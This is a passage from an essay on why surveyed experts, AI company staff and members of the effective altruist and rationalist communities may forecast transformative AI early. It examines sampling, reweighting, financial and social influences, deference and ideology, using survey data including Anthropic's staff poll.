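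Critics of these surveys have argued that too few people answered to represent the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Grace's team responded by trying to recruit more participants. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what respondents think, but it doesn't make the survey more representative if their views differ from those of the rest of the field.

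Who answers a survey could change its results considerably. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If only 15 percent of researchers answered, the lower figure would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 6 percent, if no nonrespondents agreed, to 91 percent, if they all did. Neither extreme is plausible. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be about 23 percent, which is much lower than 38 percent but still substantial.

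Response rates can be far lower than 15 percent. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3 percent, completed the survey. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they kept 121. They sent roughly 2,200 invitations to staff at AI companies and got 30 completed surveys, or about 1.4 percent. They already knew the 54 superforecasters they contacted from earlier work, and 38 of those, or 70 percent, took part. Comparing the survey's superforecasters with its AI company staff therefore means comparing most of one invited group with a very small part of the other, made up of people willing to spend about eight hours on forecasts.

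### What reweighting can repair

Researchers can correct for some of these problems by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups:

weight = group's share of the people sampled ÷ its share of the people who answered.

Of the economists whom Karger and colleagues sampled, 57 percent had more than 20 years of experience, compared with only 26 percent of those who took part. Each participant with that much experience should therefore count about 2.2 times. North Americans were 55 percent of the economists sampled but 35 percent of the participants, so each North American participant should count about 1.6 times. Karger and colleagues adjusted the weights for one trait and then the other, repeatedly, until the participants matched the economists sampled on both.

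Reweighting the economists' responses lowered their median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. The researchers did not reweight the AI experts, whose forecast stayed at 5.3 percent, so the gap between the two groups grew from 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Nobody knows which way a similar adjustment would move the AI experts' forecast. Reweighting also makes the result depend more on a few people, since the economist with the largest weight counts 13 times as much as the one with the smallest.

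The method works only if answering depends on nothing relevant except the traits that researchers have measured. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a survey that also uses reweighting, states this assumption formally:

Y ⊥ S | X.

Here Y is a person's answer, S is whether they responded, and X is their measured traits. The formula means that among people with the same traits, those who responded would give the same range of answers as those who didn't. The traits in that survey include earlier engagement with AI, which probably affects both a person's opinions and their interest in the survey. Karger and colleagues adjusted only for experience and continent.

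The assumption would fail if, for example, 200 of 1,000 senior economists expected AI to have enormous effects, and 10 percent of those 200 answered a survey but only 2.5 percent of the other 800 did. Each side would give 20 answers, so half of the respondents would expect enormous effects, when the true share is 20 percent. Counting each senior economist's answer 2.2 times would leave that share at half and give the mistaken figure more influence on the overall average. Field's survey separates respondents by career, which has the same weakness. This helps if some careers answer more often than others, but not if people interested in AI safety answer more often within each career. Field considers this possible, and the survey's response rate was about 10 percent.

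### Selection or better evidence

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of such systems existing by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad found participants partly through their professional contacts and research groups on digital minds, and they warn that people who consider digital minds plausible or important are probably overrepresented. Most participants had some connection to effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety.

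Caviola and Saad give three possible reasons why members of these communities take digital minds seriously. People who already do may seek the communities out, the communities may act as echo chambers, or members may study the question more closely and respond sensibly to what they learn. The survey can't show which explanation is right. A lopsided sample also doesn't always produce unusual forecasts. Caviola and Saad's participants put the chance of digital minds by 2100 at 65 percent, while a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers found 70 percent on a similar question.

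The main objection to explaining a field's views by selection is that people may join the field because they have seen better evidence. If the 2,000 believers in the first example had read important results that the other 8,000 had missed, outsiders should take the field's 71 percent seriously. The numbers would be the same if the believers were simply optimistic about technology in general, but then the field's agreement would add nothing to the original 20 percent.

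Grace tried to tell the explanations apart by comparing the distributions of predictions. If selection were responsible, AGI researchers' predictions should resemble the earlier part of the range for all AI researchers. If AGI researchers had better information, their predictions might be more tightly clustered, or leave out dates that only less informed researchers would give. If they were overoptimistic about their own projects, their predicted waiting times might all be shorter by the same proportion. In practice, the three explanations would produce similar curves, and all of them roughly fitted the data.

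Researchers would get better evidence by asking students for their AI timelines before they choose a specialty and again several years later. If selection explains the gap, those who go on to work on AGI should already have shorter timelines than their classmates, and their views should change little afterward. Some of them may have seen good evidence early, so researchers should also test what the students know about AI and ask for forecasts of unrelated technologies, such as fusion power. Students who are just as optimistic about fusion are probably optimistic by temperament, not because they have special knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey questions the same people repeatedly, but it recruited its experts after they had chosen their careers.

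People whose timelines shorten after they join a field may have learned something or absorbed their colleagues' opinions. A fellowship program with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and later compare the timelines of those who got in with the timelines of those who didn't. This would separate the effect of joining from the decision to apply, but it wouldn't show whether the new opinions were more accurate. Researchers would need to score forecasts against events to learn that. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on that year's questions as people who expected it later, which gives no sign that either group had better information.

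## How working at an AI company may shape a forecast

Someone who joins an AI company usually gets shares in it. They may have to convince investors or job applicants that it will succeed, they work among people who believe in its mission, and they use models that the public hasn't seen. Any of these could lead them to predict transformative AI sooner. Owning shares, having to promote the company and working among believers could do so even if AI were advancing slowly, so any effect they have on a forecast is probably bias. Daily use of new models could give staff real knowledge, but it could also lead them to assume that other people's work resembles their own.

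If researchers could observe them separately, these four influences would leave different traces.

| Influence | Who should expect AGI soonest | What should happen when someone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | People with the most shares | Their timeline lengthens once they have sold |
| Attracting investors and staff | People who speak for the company, when they speak in public | Their public forecast moves toward their private one |
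| Shared mission | People who joined for the mission or have absorbed it | Little changes while they keep the same friends |
| Daily use of the newest models | Heavy users, whoever employs them | Little changes until their experience is out of date |

### Shares and mission

Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, so its staff may have a lot of money at stake. Owning shares gives employees a stronger reason to say that AGI is close than to believe it, because telling investors so might raise the share price, but a private opinion doesn't. Shares could still affect belief, because people often accept weak evidence for pleasant conclusions. It's pleasant to think that your shares will make you rich, though less so for employees who expect AGI to endanger everyone.

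Some insiders think that their colleagues influence them more than their shares do. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains his move from a major funder of AI safety work to an AI company. On LessWrong, a commenter on the post who holds Anthropic equity listed pressures on their own judgment, including their social environment, a secure high-status job and the "inner ring dynamics" of being in the know. They thought the equity contributed only a "tiny tiny fraction" of the pressure, but acknowledged that readers might not believe them, and people are poor judges of their own motives. Carlsmith's post also shows how a company can influence what its staff publish without telling them what to think. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but he had shown the text to Anthropic's communications team before publishing it.

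According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the company's charter commits it to building advanced AI responsibly and for everyone's long-term good. Someone who changed careers to pursue that goal would find the decision harder to justify if AGI were 50 years away, which gives them a motive to believe that it's close. Often, though, the belief comes before the job, so the job can't have caused it. Deep Ganguli, who studies AI's social effects at Anthropic, was at Stanford in May 2020 when he read OpenAI's research on GPT-3. According to Index.vn's *Anthropic's nine-member AI safety team tasked with guarding against risks*, he came to expect major social change within five years, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark invited him to join only after that.

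### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its employees and American adults mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) published the results in October in *The AI expectations gap*. The company was studying its own staff, and its chief economist, Peter McCrory, is one of the report's five authors. Two others, Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, are academic economists. Korinek also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, according to Park (2026) in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed summary in Korean.

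| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 10,980 | 1,334 |
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could do 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| Say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
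| Economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The polling company Morning Consult recruited the adults from an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic didn't weight the staff answers, which came from every department. Adults could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. Park reports that 12 to 21 percent of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out. If they had been counted as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the public figure would be between 31 and 34 percent instead of 39. These differences in method don't come close to explaining a gap of 52 points. When Morning Consult asked a new sample of 7,613 adults in September, the public figure rose to 44 percent.

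Sacher and colleagues calculated the 17.1 percent growth figure by feeding each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model; no respondent predicted it directly. The model produces a high figure, 5.4 percent, even from ordinary people's answers. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth around 2030, the median answer was about 2.5 percent. Both figures in the last row of the table therefore depend heavily on how the model turns capabilities into growth.

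Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the growth gap. A simple calculation, much cruder than Anthropic's model, shows how they can. Suppose AI takes on a share *s* of someone's work, and those tasks then take a fraction *f* of their former time. The person's output per hour is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − s + s × f).

The more work someone expects AI to do, the more their forecast depends on how much time they think it saves. If AI takes on 28 percent of the work and halves the time that work needs, output per hour rises by 16 percent. If it takes on 75 percent, output per hour rises by 60 percent when AI halves the time and by 129 percent when it cuts the time to a quarter.

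Anthropic staff expected more unemployment than American workers did. Most staff thought the US rate would be above 12 percent in 2030, while most American workers expected about 8 percent or less, according to Sina's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026). The rate at the time was 4.2 percent. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected more unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong.

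Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups seem to differ in their experiences of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labor market. This counts against the idea that Anthropic's employees have absorbed unusual economic views from its culture, but it doesn't rule out bias. A person with a motive to believe in AI could overestimate what it will be able to do in 2030, then reason about jobs exactly as everyone else does. The relationship is also only a correlation, and people who find AI impressive or frightening in general may give high answers to both questions.

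### What the survey can and cannot separate

Everyone in the staff sample works for Anthropic, under the same charter and with access to its tools. Comparing them with the public measures the combined effect of company shares, mission and experience, plus any differences that predate their hiring. Anthropic's *Economics* page lists an article titled "Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future". The word "shapes" implies causation, which a single comparison between employees and outsiders can't establish.

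Staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do today, which narrows the possible explanations for their differences. If employees exaggerated AI's abilities out of loyalty, we would expect them to rate today's AI higher than the public does. We would expect the same if they had seen much better unreleased models, unless they were answering only about public ones. The groups disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Staff have relevant experience from watching successive models improve up close, but they also work for a company whose plans depend on that improvement continuing.

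The kind of work people do explains part of the gap. Sina reports that people in technology, business and finance expected AI to take over more of their work than people in skilled trades, production and transport did. Few of those outside Anthropic can have much money at stake. Because people were answering about their own jobs, a programmer who says 80 percent and a roofer who says 5 percent may both be right. The question about a Nobel-level discovery is a better test of disagreement, because everyone was forecasting the same event.

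The industry staff in Field's small survey had no such confidence in AI's progress, but they didn't all work at leading AI companies, so something particular to those companies could still affect their employees' forecasts.

Anthropic could learn more by comparing employees who use the same tools but own different amounts of stock. If the larger shareholders expected faster progress, that would suggest financial bias, although people who expect fast progress may also be less willing to sell. Surveying heavy users of Claude at hospitals or law firms would help isolate the effect of experience with the tools. The company could also ask the same employees for forecasts before and after they try a new model, and check later whether the revised forecasts were more accurate.

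### Knowledge or unusual work

Anthropic's employees have good reason to think that AI can change work quickly, because their own experience gives them evidence that most economists lack. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. They also tracked individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, reports from the same study that the average non-technical employee used AI for coding twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month the following May.

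In *Import AI 458* (2026), Clark tries to understand AI's advance partly through his own experience and Anthropic's. McCrory goes further. According to Sina, he told Business Insider that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy, and that changes inside the company may show what is coming for society.

If Anthropic's 18-month lead applied equally to all workplaces, the claim would be easy to test, because by early 2028 about 59 percent of Americans who use AI at work should say that it cuts suitable tasks to a quarter of their former time or less, up from 26 percent. But Anthropic is unusual. Its work is mostly digital, its employees chose to work at an AI company, and Sina notes that they have bigger budgets for AI tools than most workers and often try models before release. A hospital can't close the gap just by waiting, because it has patients to examine, rules to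 follow and old software to replace.

The reported time savings may be wrong too, at Anthropic and elsewhere. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. The trial shows that even people who use AI all day can misjudge how much time it saves. It doesn't show that Anthropic's gains are imaginary, because the tools have improved enormously since then and Wilmers and colleagues measured output directly.

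Using AI every day can also show employees what limits its effects. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Zhou reports that the agents spend 80 percent of their time waiting for people to reply. An employee who saw this might expect very capable AI soon but a slower effect on the economy, so daily use doesn't have to push every forecast in the same direction.

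### The argument that AGI predictions serve the industry

Critics of AI companies often ask who gains when people believe the companies' employees, rather than what those employees have experienced. The AI Now Institute, a research organization that opposes the concentration of power in large technology companies, argues that the promise of AGI is central to the industry's pitch for investment. Building bigger models takes enormous computing power, and investors will keep paying for it only if they expect something extraordinary. The prospect of AGI also makes present harms look acceptable. AI Now cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about data center emissions because he thought AI was more likely than people to solve climate change.

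AI Now thinks that warnings of catastrophe also help the industry, because they make flawed products sound all-powerful and encourage governments to race against China. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and calls their warnings "politics masked as predictions". In his account, they present themselves as reluctant guardians against a future disaster, a role that requires a lot of capital and little regulation. He adds that governments meanwhile pay less attention to people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance.

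Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an earlier version of this argument from inside the rationalist community. In her 2019 post "The AI Timelines Scam", she argued that predictions of imminent AI attract more funding than cautious ones, and cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s as a precedent. She described an AI organization that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them might help somebody build AGI sooner. Outsiders couldn't check that claim, and today they can't check what companies hint about unreleased models. But companies eventually release many of these models, and outsiders can then see whether the hints were justified.

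These arguments give good reasons to distrust a sales pitch, but they don't show that AGI is far away, because a company can profit from a true prediction as well as a false one. As evidence that it is, AI Now cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But a researcher can doubt scaling and still expect new methods to produce AGI soon. The association published the survey in March 2025, 17 months before Anthropic polled its staff, and AI has improved a great deal since.

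It matters whether "politics masked as predictions" means that executives don't believe what they say or that their position has led them to believe it. The staff survey is evidence against insincerity. Sina reports that the median employee expected AI to be capable of 95 percent of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. The poll was internal, so employees had no investors to impress. Anthropic had more to gain from publishing the results. Its *Announcements* page shows that it began presenting its shares to investors on November 10, less than four weeks after the survey appeared.

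The company's leaders also speak differently about AI and jobs, which we might not expect if its forecasts were only a sales message. Dario Amodei has repeatedly warned of mass unemployment. Insurance Business' *Is AI going to lead to 20% unemployment* reports that Clark, at a conference during the 2026 spring meetings of the IMF and World Bank, would say only that there was "some potential weakness in early graduate employment", and insisted that mass unemployment is a choice. McCrory argued in July that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. The three statements are compatible, since McCrory was describing the past and Amodei the future, but they aren't a coordinated pitch. Ganguli is uncomfortable with warning about job losses while selling the product.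 "It feels like we might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths," he said, in remarks that Hvylya's *Both sides of our mouths* takes from TIME.

### People who leave, and leaders who ask for a slowdown

If money were the main reason for forecasters' short timelines, those who gave it up should become less convinced of them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and still warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He also accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which is unlikely to promote either company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, co-wrote *AI 2027* after leaving OpenAI in 2024. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would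 not take the shares.

These cases show that not everyone who predicts AGI soon is doing it for the money. They are weaker evidence of how common financial bias is, because the departures that make the news are unrepresentative. Someone who resigns in alarm has a reason to publish a letter, while someone who decides that AGI is decades away can take another job without the public hearing about it. A company could correct for this by asking every departing employee for a forecast and asking again two years later.

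People who leave an AI company may also keep their shares, their friends and their beliefs about the mission, and some acquire a new financial stake. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, and AI Now cites a report that his startup was soon worth $30 billion. His departure is therefore much weaker evidence about the influence of money than Kokotajlo's.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, which looks like asking to earn less. He has also written in an essay on his website that transparency laws and controls on chip exports "are not enough". O'Sullivan's theory can explain a leader who warns of disaster, but less easily one who asks for binding limits, because O'Sullivan thinks the guardian's role requires minimal regulation. If investment, warnings and requests for regulation were all treated as equal proof of self-interest, no behavior could count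 against the theory.

But a slowdown that applies to everyone hurts a leading company much less than slowing down alone. Anthropic acknowledges this in a policy paper on job losses, which argues that a firm acting by itself "simply cedes the market" to its rivals. A general limit could even protect a company's lead. A company can sincerely fear AI and also prefer rules that suit it, so the details of its proposals reveal more about its motives than the fact that it asks for limits. When a draft AI bill from Anthropic leaked, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

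### Interests on the skeptical side

Some people in the industry have a financial reason to doubt claims that AGI has arrived. AI Now reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Under the contract at the time, Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newer technology once AGI arrived, so it would benefit from a later declaration. In early 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed claims of reaching AGI as "benchmark hacking" and said that the real benchmark was world economic growth of 10 percent. AI Now quotes his growth benchmark to support its own criticism of AI tests but doesn't mention what Microsoft stood to gain.

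It also quotes Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer of Hugging Face, who thinks that current tests reward AI for being an obedient student instead of an original thinker. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models, many of them small, and would have less to offer if one company's system could soon do everything. Yann LeCun, who argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, has founded a startup to develop an alternative. He held that view before he founded the startup, so it was probably his reason for founding it, just as many people join Anthropic because they already expect AGI soon.

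Critics outside the industry also have interests, though usually much smaller ones. AI Now and O'Sullivan want more attention for the harms AI causes today, and they compete for it with people who warn about superintelligence. That gives them a motive to think AGI is distant, but nobody has surveyed such critics to find out how much the motive affects their forecasts.

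## How effective altruist and rationalist culture may shape a forecast

People can expect transformative AI soon without owning shares in an AI company or having worked at one. If they are effective altruists or rationalists, critics usually attribute their forecasts to the ideas these communities inherited and to the way members fund, hire and persuade one another.

### Where the ideas came from

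Critics trace these forecasts to Singularitarianism, a movement that formed in the 1980s and 1990s. Its members expected a "Singularity", a point after which accelerating technology would change human life beyond recognition. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), Vinge thought it would happen between 2005 and 2030. Kurzweil expected it somewhat later.

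Some of the links from that period to today's forecasters are well documented. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the Singularity and founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Transformer reports that many prominent safety researchers credit his writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel endorsed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Altman has written of "Moore's Law for everything", which extends the regular doubling of transistors on a chip to technology as a whole.

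Other links are inferred. In his book, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on expert surveys instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that Singularitarian ideas still influenced the book through the experts' answers, since such ideas were common among AI researchers at the time. The survey by Müller and Bostrom can be used to partly test this. Even without the respondents from AGI conferences, its median dates support Bostrom's conclusion that human-level AI would probably arrive by mid-century. His expectation that superintelligence might soon follow depends more on the AGI group, who were much more confident of it than the other respondents.

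Fisher and Severini also find the old argument in a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who distances himself from the movement. But people can arrive at the same argument independently. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and inferred a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fear of losing control to machines also has sources outside Singularitarianism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer.

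The communities seem to have inherited Vinge's argument for an intelligence explosion more than a date for it. Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco concerns an intelligence explosion, the central event in Vinge's fiction. Today, though, a forecaster could take the idea seriously without having heard of Vinge. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites a recent METR assessment that found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration is probably due to AI itself.

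### A study of the community

The best-known study of how this community works is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), in which Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues looked at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers from the same forums. The people who advised the student on what to believe also helped choose the student's career.

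*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn of a possible "monoculture", because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes making the community's claims easier for outsiders to check. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they can't show that this one is unusually closed. Academic economists also share jargon, recommend one another's students and care about reputation. The study also didn't measure whether taking part in the community changes anyone's timeline.

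The critics also share an outlook. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday whose editors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, believe that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

### Funding

If funding shapes forecasts, people who depend on a particular donor should have timelines closer to the donor's than equally informed people with other sources of income do. Their timelines should also shift when they change donors. The available evidence shows how concentrated the money is, but doesn't test either prediction.

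Besides Coefficient Giving, a "tight circle" of donors aligned with effective altruism pays for much of the training of new safety researchers, according to Transformer. Donors may influence what those researchers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how models work, to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But donors can make a research topic popular without changing researchers' views on when AGI will arrive.

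The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 was a rough test of whether the effective altruist community's beliefs depended on money from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He had committed large sums to effective altruist causes through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when the company went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterward, which is some evidence that its beliefs did not depend on that money, although other donors remained.

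Coefficient Giving has also funded work that doesn't flatter its community, including Transformer's journalism and the survey by Karger and colleagues, whose respondents forecast modest growth.

Some critics now worry more about the movement's ties to industry. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies. Those ties might lead members to play down AI's dangers, while donors who worry about extinction might reward members for emphasizing them. Both pressures could encourage short timelines, because AI companies and safety charities seem more important if AGI is near.

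### Hiring

An organization that hires people who already agree will produce similar forecasts, just as a field that attracts believers will. We expect its staff to have held their views before they joined and to disagree less than equally qualified people elsewhere.

Informal recruitment saves time in a field that moves quickly, but it favors people whom the effective altruist and rationalist community has already influenced. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows. The AI Alignment Forum, an invitation-only offshoot of LessWrong, expects new members to earn the trust of existing ones, even if they work on alignment professionally.

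Effective altruists argued over this problem in 2025, after former staff of Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Some were dismayed that forecasters had gone on to speed up AI. One participant warned that if Epoch responded by hiring only people committed to short timelines, its forecasts would just reflect its hiring criteria. Another replied that Epoch could hire people with varied opinions as long as they shared a norm against profiting from the AI boom. The first answered that any norm strong enough to work would deter the people who disagreed.

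I think... 

Forecasts often begin with those two words, even when the date that follows came from somebody else.

### Deference

Suppose ten people forecast the arrival of AGI independently. Each is typically wrong by ten years and is as likely to be early as late. Their average will typically be wrong by about three years (10 ÷ √10), because their errors partly cancel out. Now suppose all ten adopt the date of one respected writer, who is no more reliable than they are. A survey will still contain ten answers, but their average will typically be wrong by ten years, because all ten repeat the same forecast.

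Most deference is partial. Suppose each of *n* people gives a weight *w* to the writer's date and the rest to an independent estimate of their own. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the group's average is as accurate as the average of

1 ÷ (w² + (1 − w)² ÷ n)

independent forecasters.

| Weight on the writer's date | Ten people are worth | A thousand people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1,000 |
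| 25% | 8.4 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If a thousand people each give half the weight to the same writer's forecast and half to their own independent estimate, their average is only about as accurate as that of four independent forecasters. Their answers are also spread only half as widely as their independent estimates would be, so the group looks more certain than it should.

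People who defer to someone else's forecast copy its error, whether it is too early or too late. Deference biases forecasts toward early dates if a community respects people partly because they expect AGI soon. It can also be sensible for an individual, because a newcomer who copies a real expert will probably do better than one who guesses. But anyone counting opinions should count the expert's forecast and the copies of it as one.

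If deference is common, members' forecasts should cluster around those of a few leaders and move when the leaders change their minds. Community members worry about this. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety experts to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to others. Members also criticize their leaders. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* came out of a contest to find weaknesses in prominent arguments, and it examines those of a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. These examples don't show how much weight members give to other people's forecasts. A survey could measure this by asking for two forecasts, one based only on the respondent's own reasoning and one that also takes other people's opinions into account.

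### Belief as a mark of membership

People may also hold on to a belief because they would lose their place in a group if they gave it up. A superforecaster made this argument in a discussion among effective altruists, describing rationalists as a small group with a strong sense of superiority to outsiders. The superforecaster thought that belief in high AI risk was fairly central to rationalists' identity, and that such groups don't usually assess their central beliefs dispassionately. The superforecaster acknowledged that rationalists might be an exception because they value changing their minds, and that they know more about AI risk than superforecasters do. The superforecaster's own views had been moving toward those of the rationalists.

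Someone replied that people who feel good about changing their minds will do it more often, and that these changes tend to bring them closer to the truth. They conceded that the community is somewhat insular. Whether this reply is right depends on which beliefs members are willing to change. Another effective altruist observed that people in AI safety readily change their minds about whether AI will take over suddenly or gradually, or whether language models will lead to AGI, but rarely give up the belief that AGI is near and will be unlike any earlier technology. We would expect this pattern if the belief marked membership in the community, but also if the evidence for it were good. Commenters objected that the description doesn't fit AI safety researchers outside effective altruism, many of whom consider these outcomes only likely enough to worry about.

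Field found two clusters of opinion, which could mean that people adopt a group's views as a package. The clusters could also have formed because many of the opinions are logically connected. For example, someone who expects AI to develop a drive for self-preservation has a reason to think that catastrophic risks deserve attention. Correlations between AI timelines and opinions unrelated to AI would be better evidence of group identity.

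In an April 2025 post, a member of the movement predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent at the start of 2030. The member also accused people who expect AGI soon of quoting ever smaller numbers to one another and of being intolerant of disagreement. Most replies addressed the post's technical arguments. One argument was that AI models scored close to zero on a set of puzzles that people find easy. A commenter answered that scores on such tests can jump within a generation or two of models, and they have since done so. The thread isn't evidence that people can dissent without social consequences, because those who feared the consequences might never have posted.

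### Turning judgment into numbers

Effective altruists and rationalists often express their beliefs as probabilities, even about events with no precedent. Critics say this makes guesses look like measurements. If they're right, we should see numbers that are more precise than the reasoning behind them justifies, and people should drop the caveats as they repeat those numbers.

The title of *AI 2027* leaves out a qualification. Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that 2027 was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, when they published the scenario. Their medians were "somewhat longer". The mode and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 12 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 11 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 9 percent in 2030 and 8 percent in 2031, with smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but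 there is an 88 percent chance that AGI won't arrive then, and the cumulative chance reaches 50 percent only at the end of 2031.

Pinker also reports that Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. This estimate can only be a judgment, because there are no past cases to check it against.

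Writing down a number can help a forecaster notice a mistake, and it doesn't make the forecast earlier. In a 2023 discussion, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, suggested that leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in about ten years. By 2025, he expected them to reach that revenue in 2028 or 2029, and he told his colleague Matthew Barnett that this error had changed his mind more than AI's progress in mathematics had. If he had predicted only that revenue would grow slowly, he would have had trouble telling how wrong he was.

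### Ideology and religion

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the problem lies in the values behind AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they consider closely related. The *TESCREAL* page of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists and extropians want to use technology to overcome human limits, cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

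Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the framework motivating much of the pursuit of AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

For forecasting, the best reply is that the argument is about whether people should build AGI, not when they will. A person could accept everything Gebru and Torres say about eugenics and still expect AGI by 2030. Their account might even be a reason to expect it sooner, because people who believe that AGI will bring utopia will spend heavily to build it. The seven movements also include both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to stop it. Globaia notes in a summary of the paper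 that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described.

Torres now has a professional stake in the argument too. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) announces plans for an anti-TESCREAL institute and invites readers to fund it. The institute would have more to do if these movements were powerful, but that doesn't make the criticism false.

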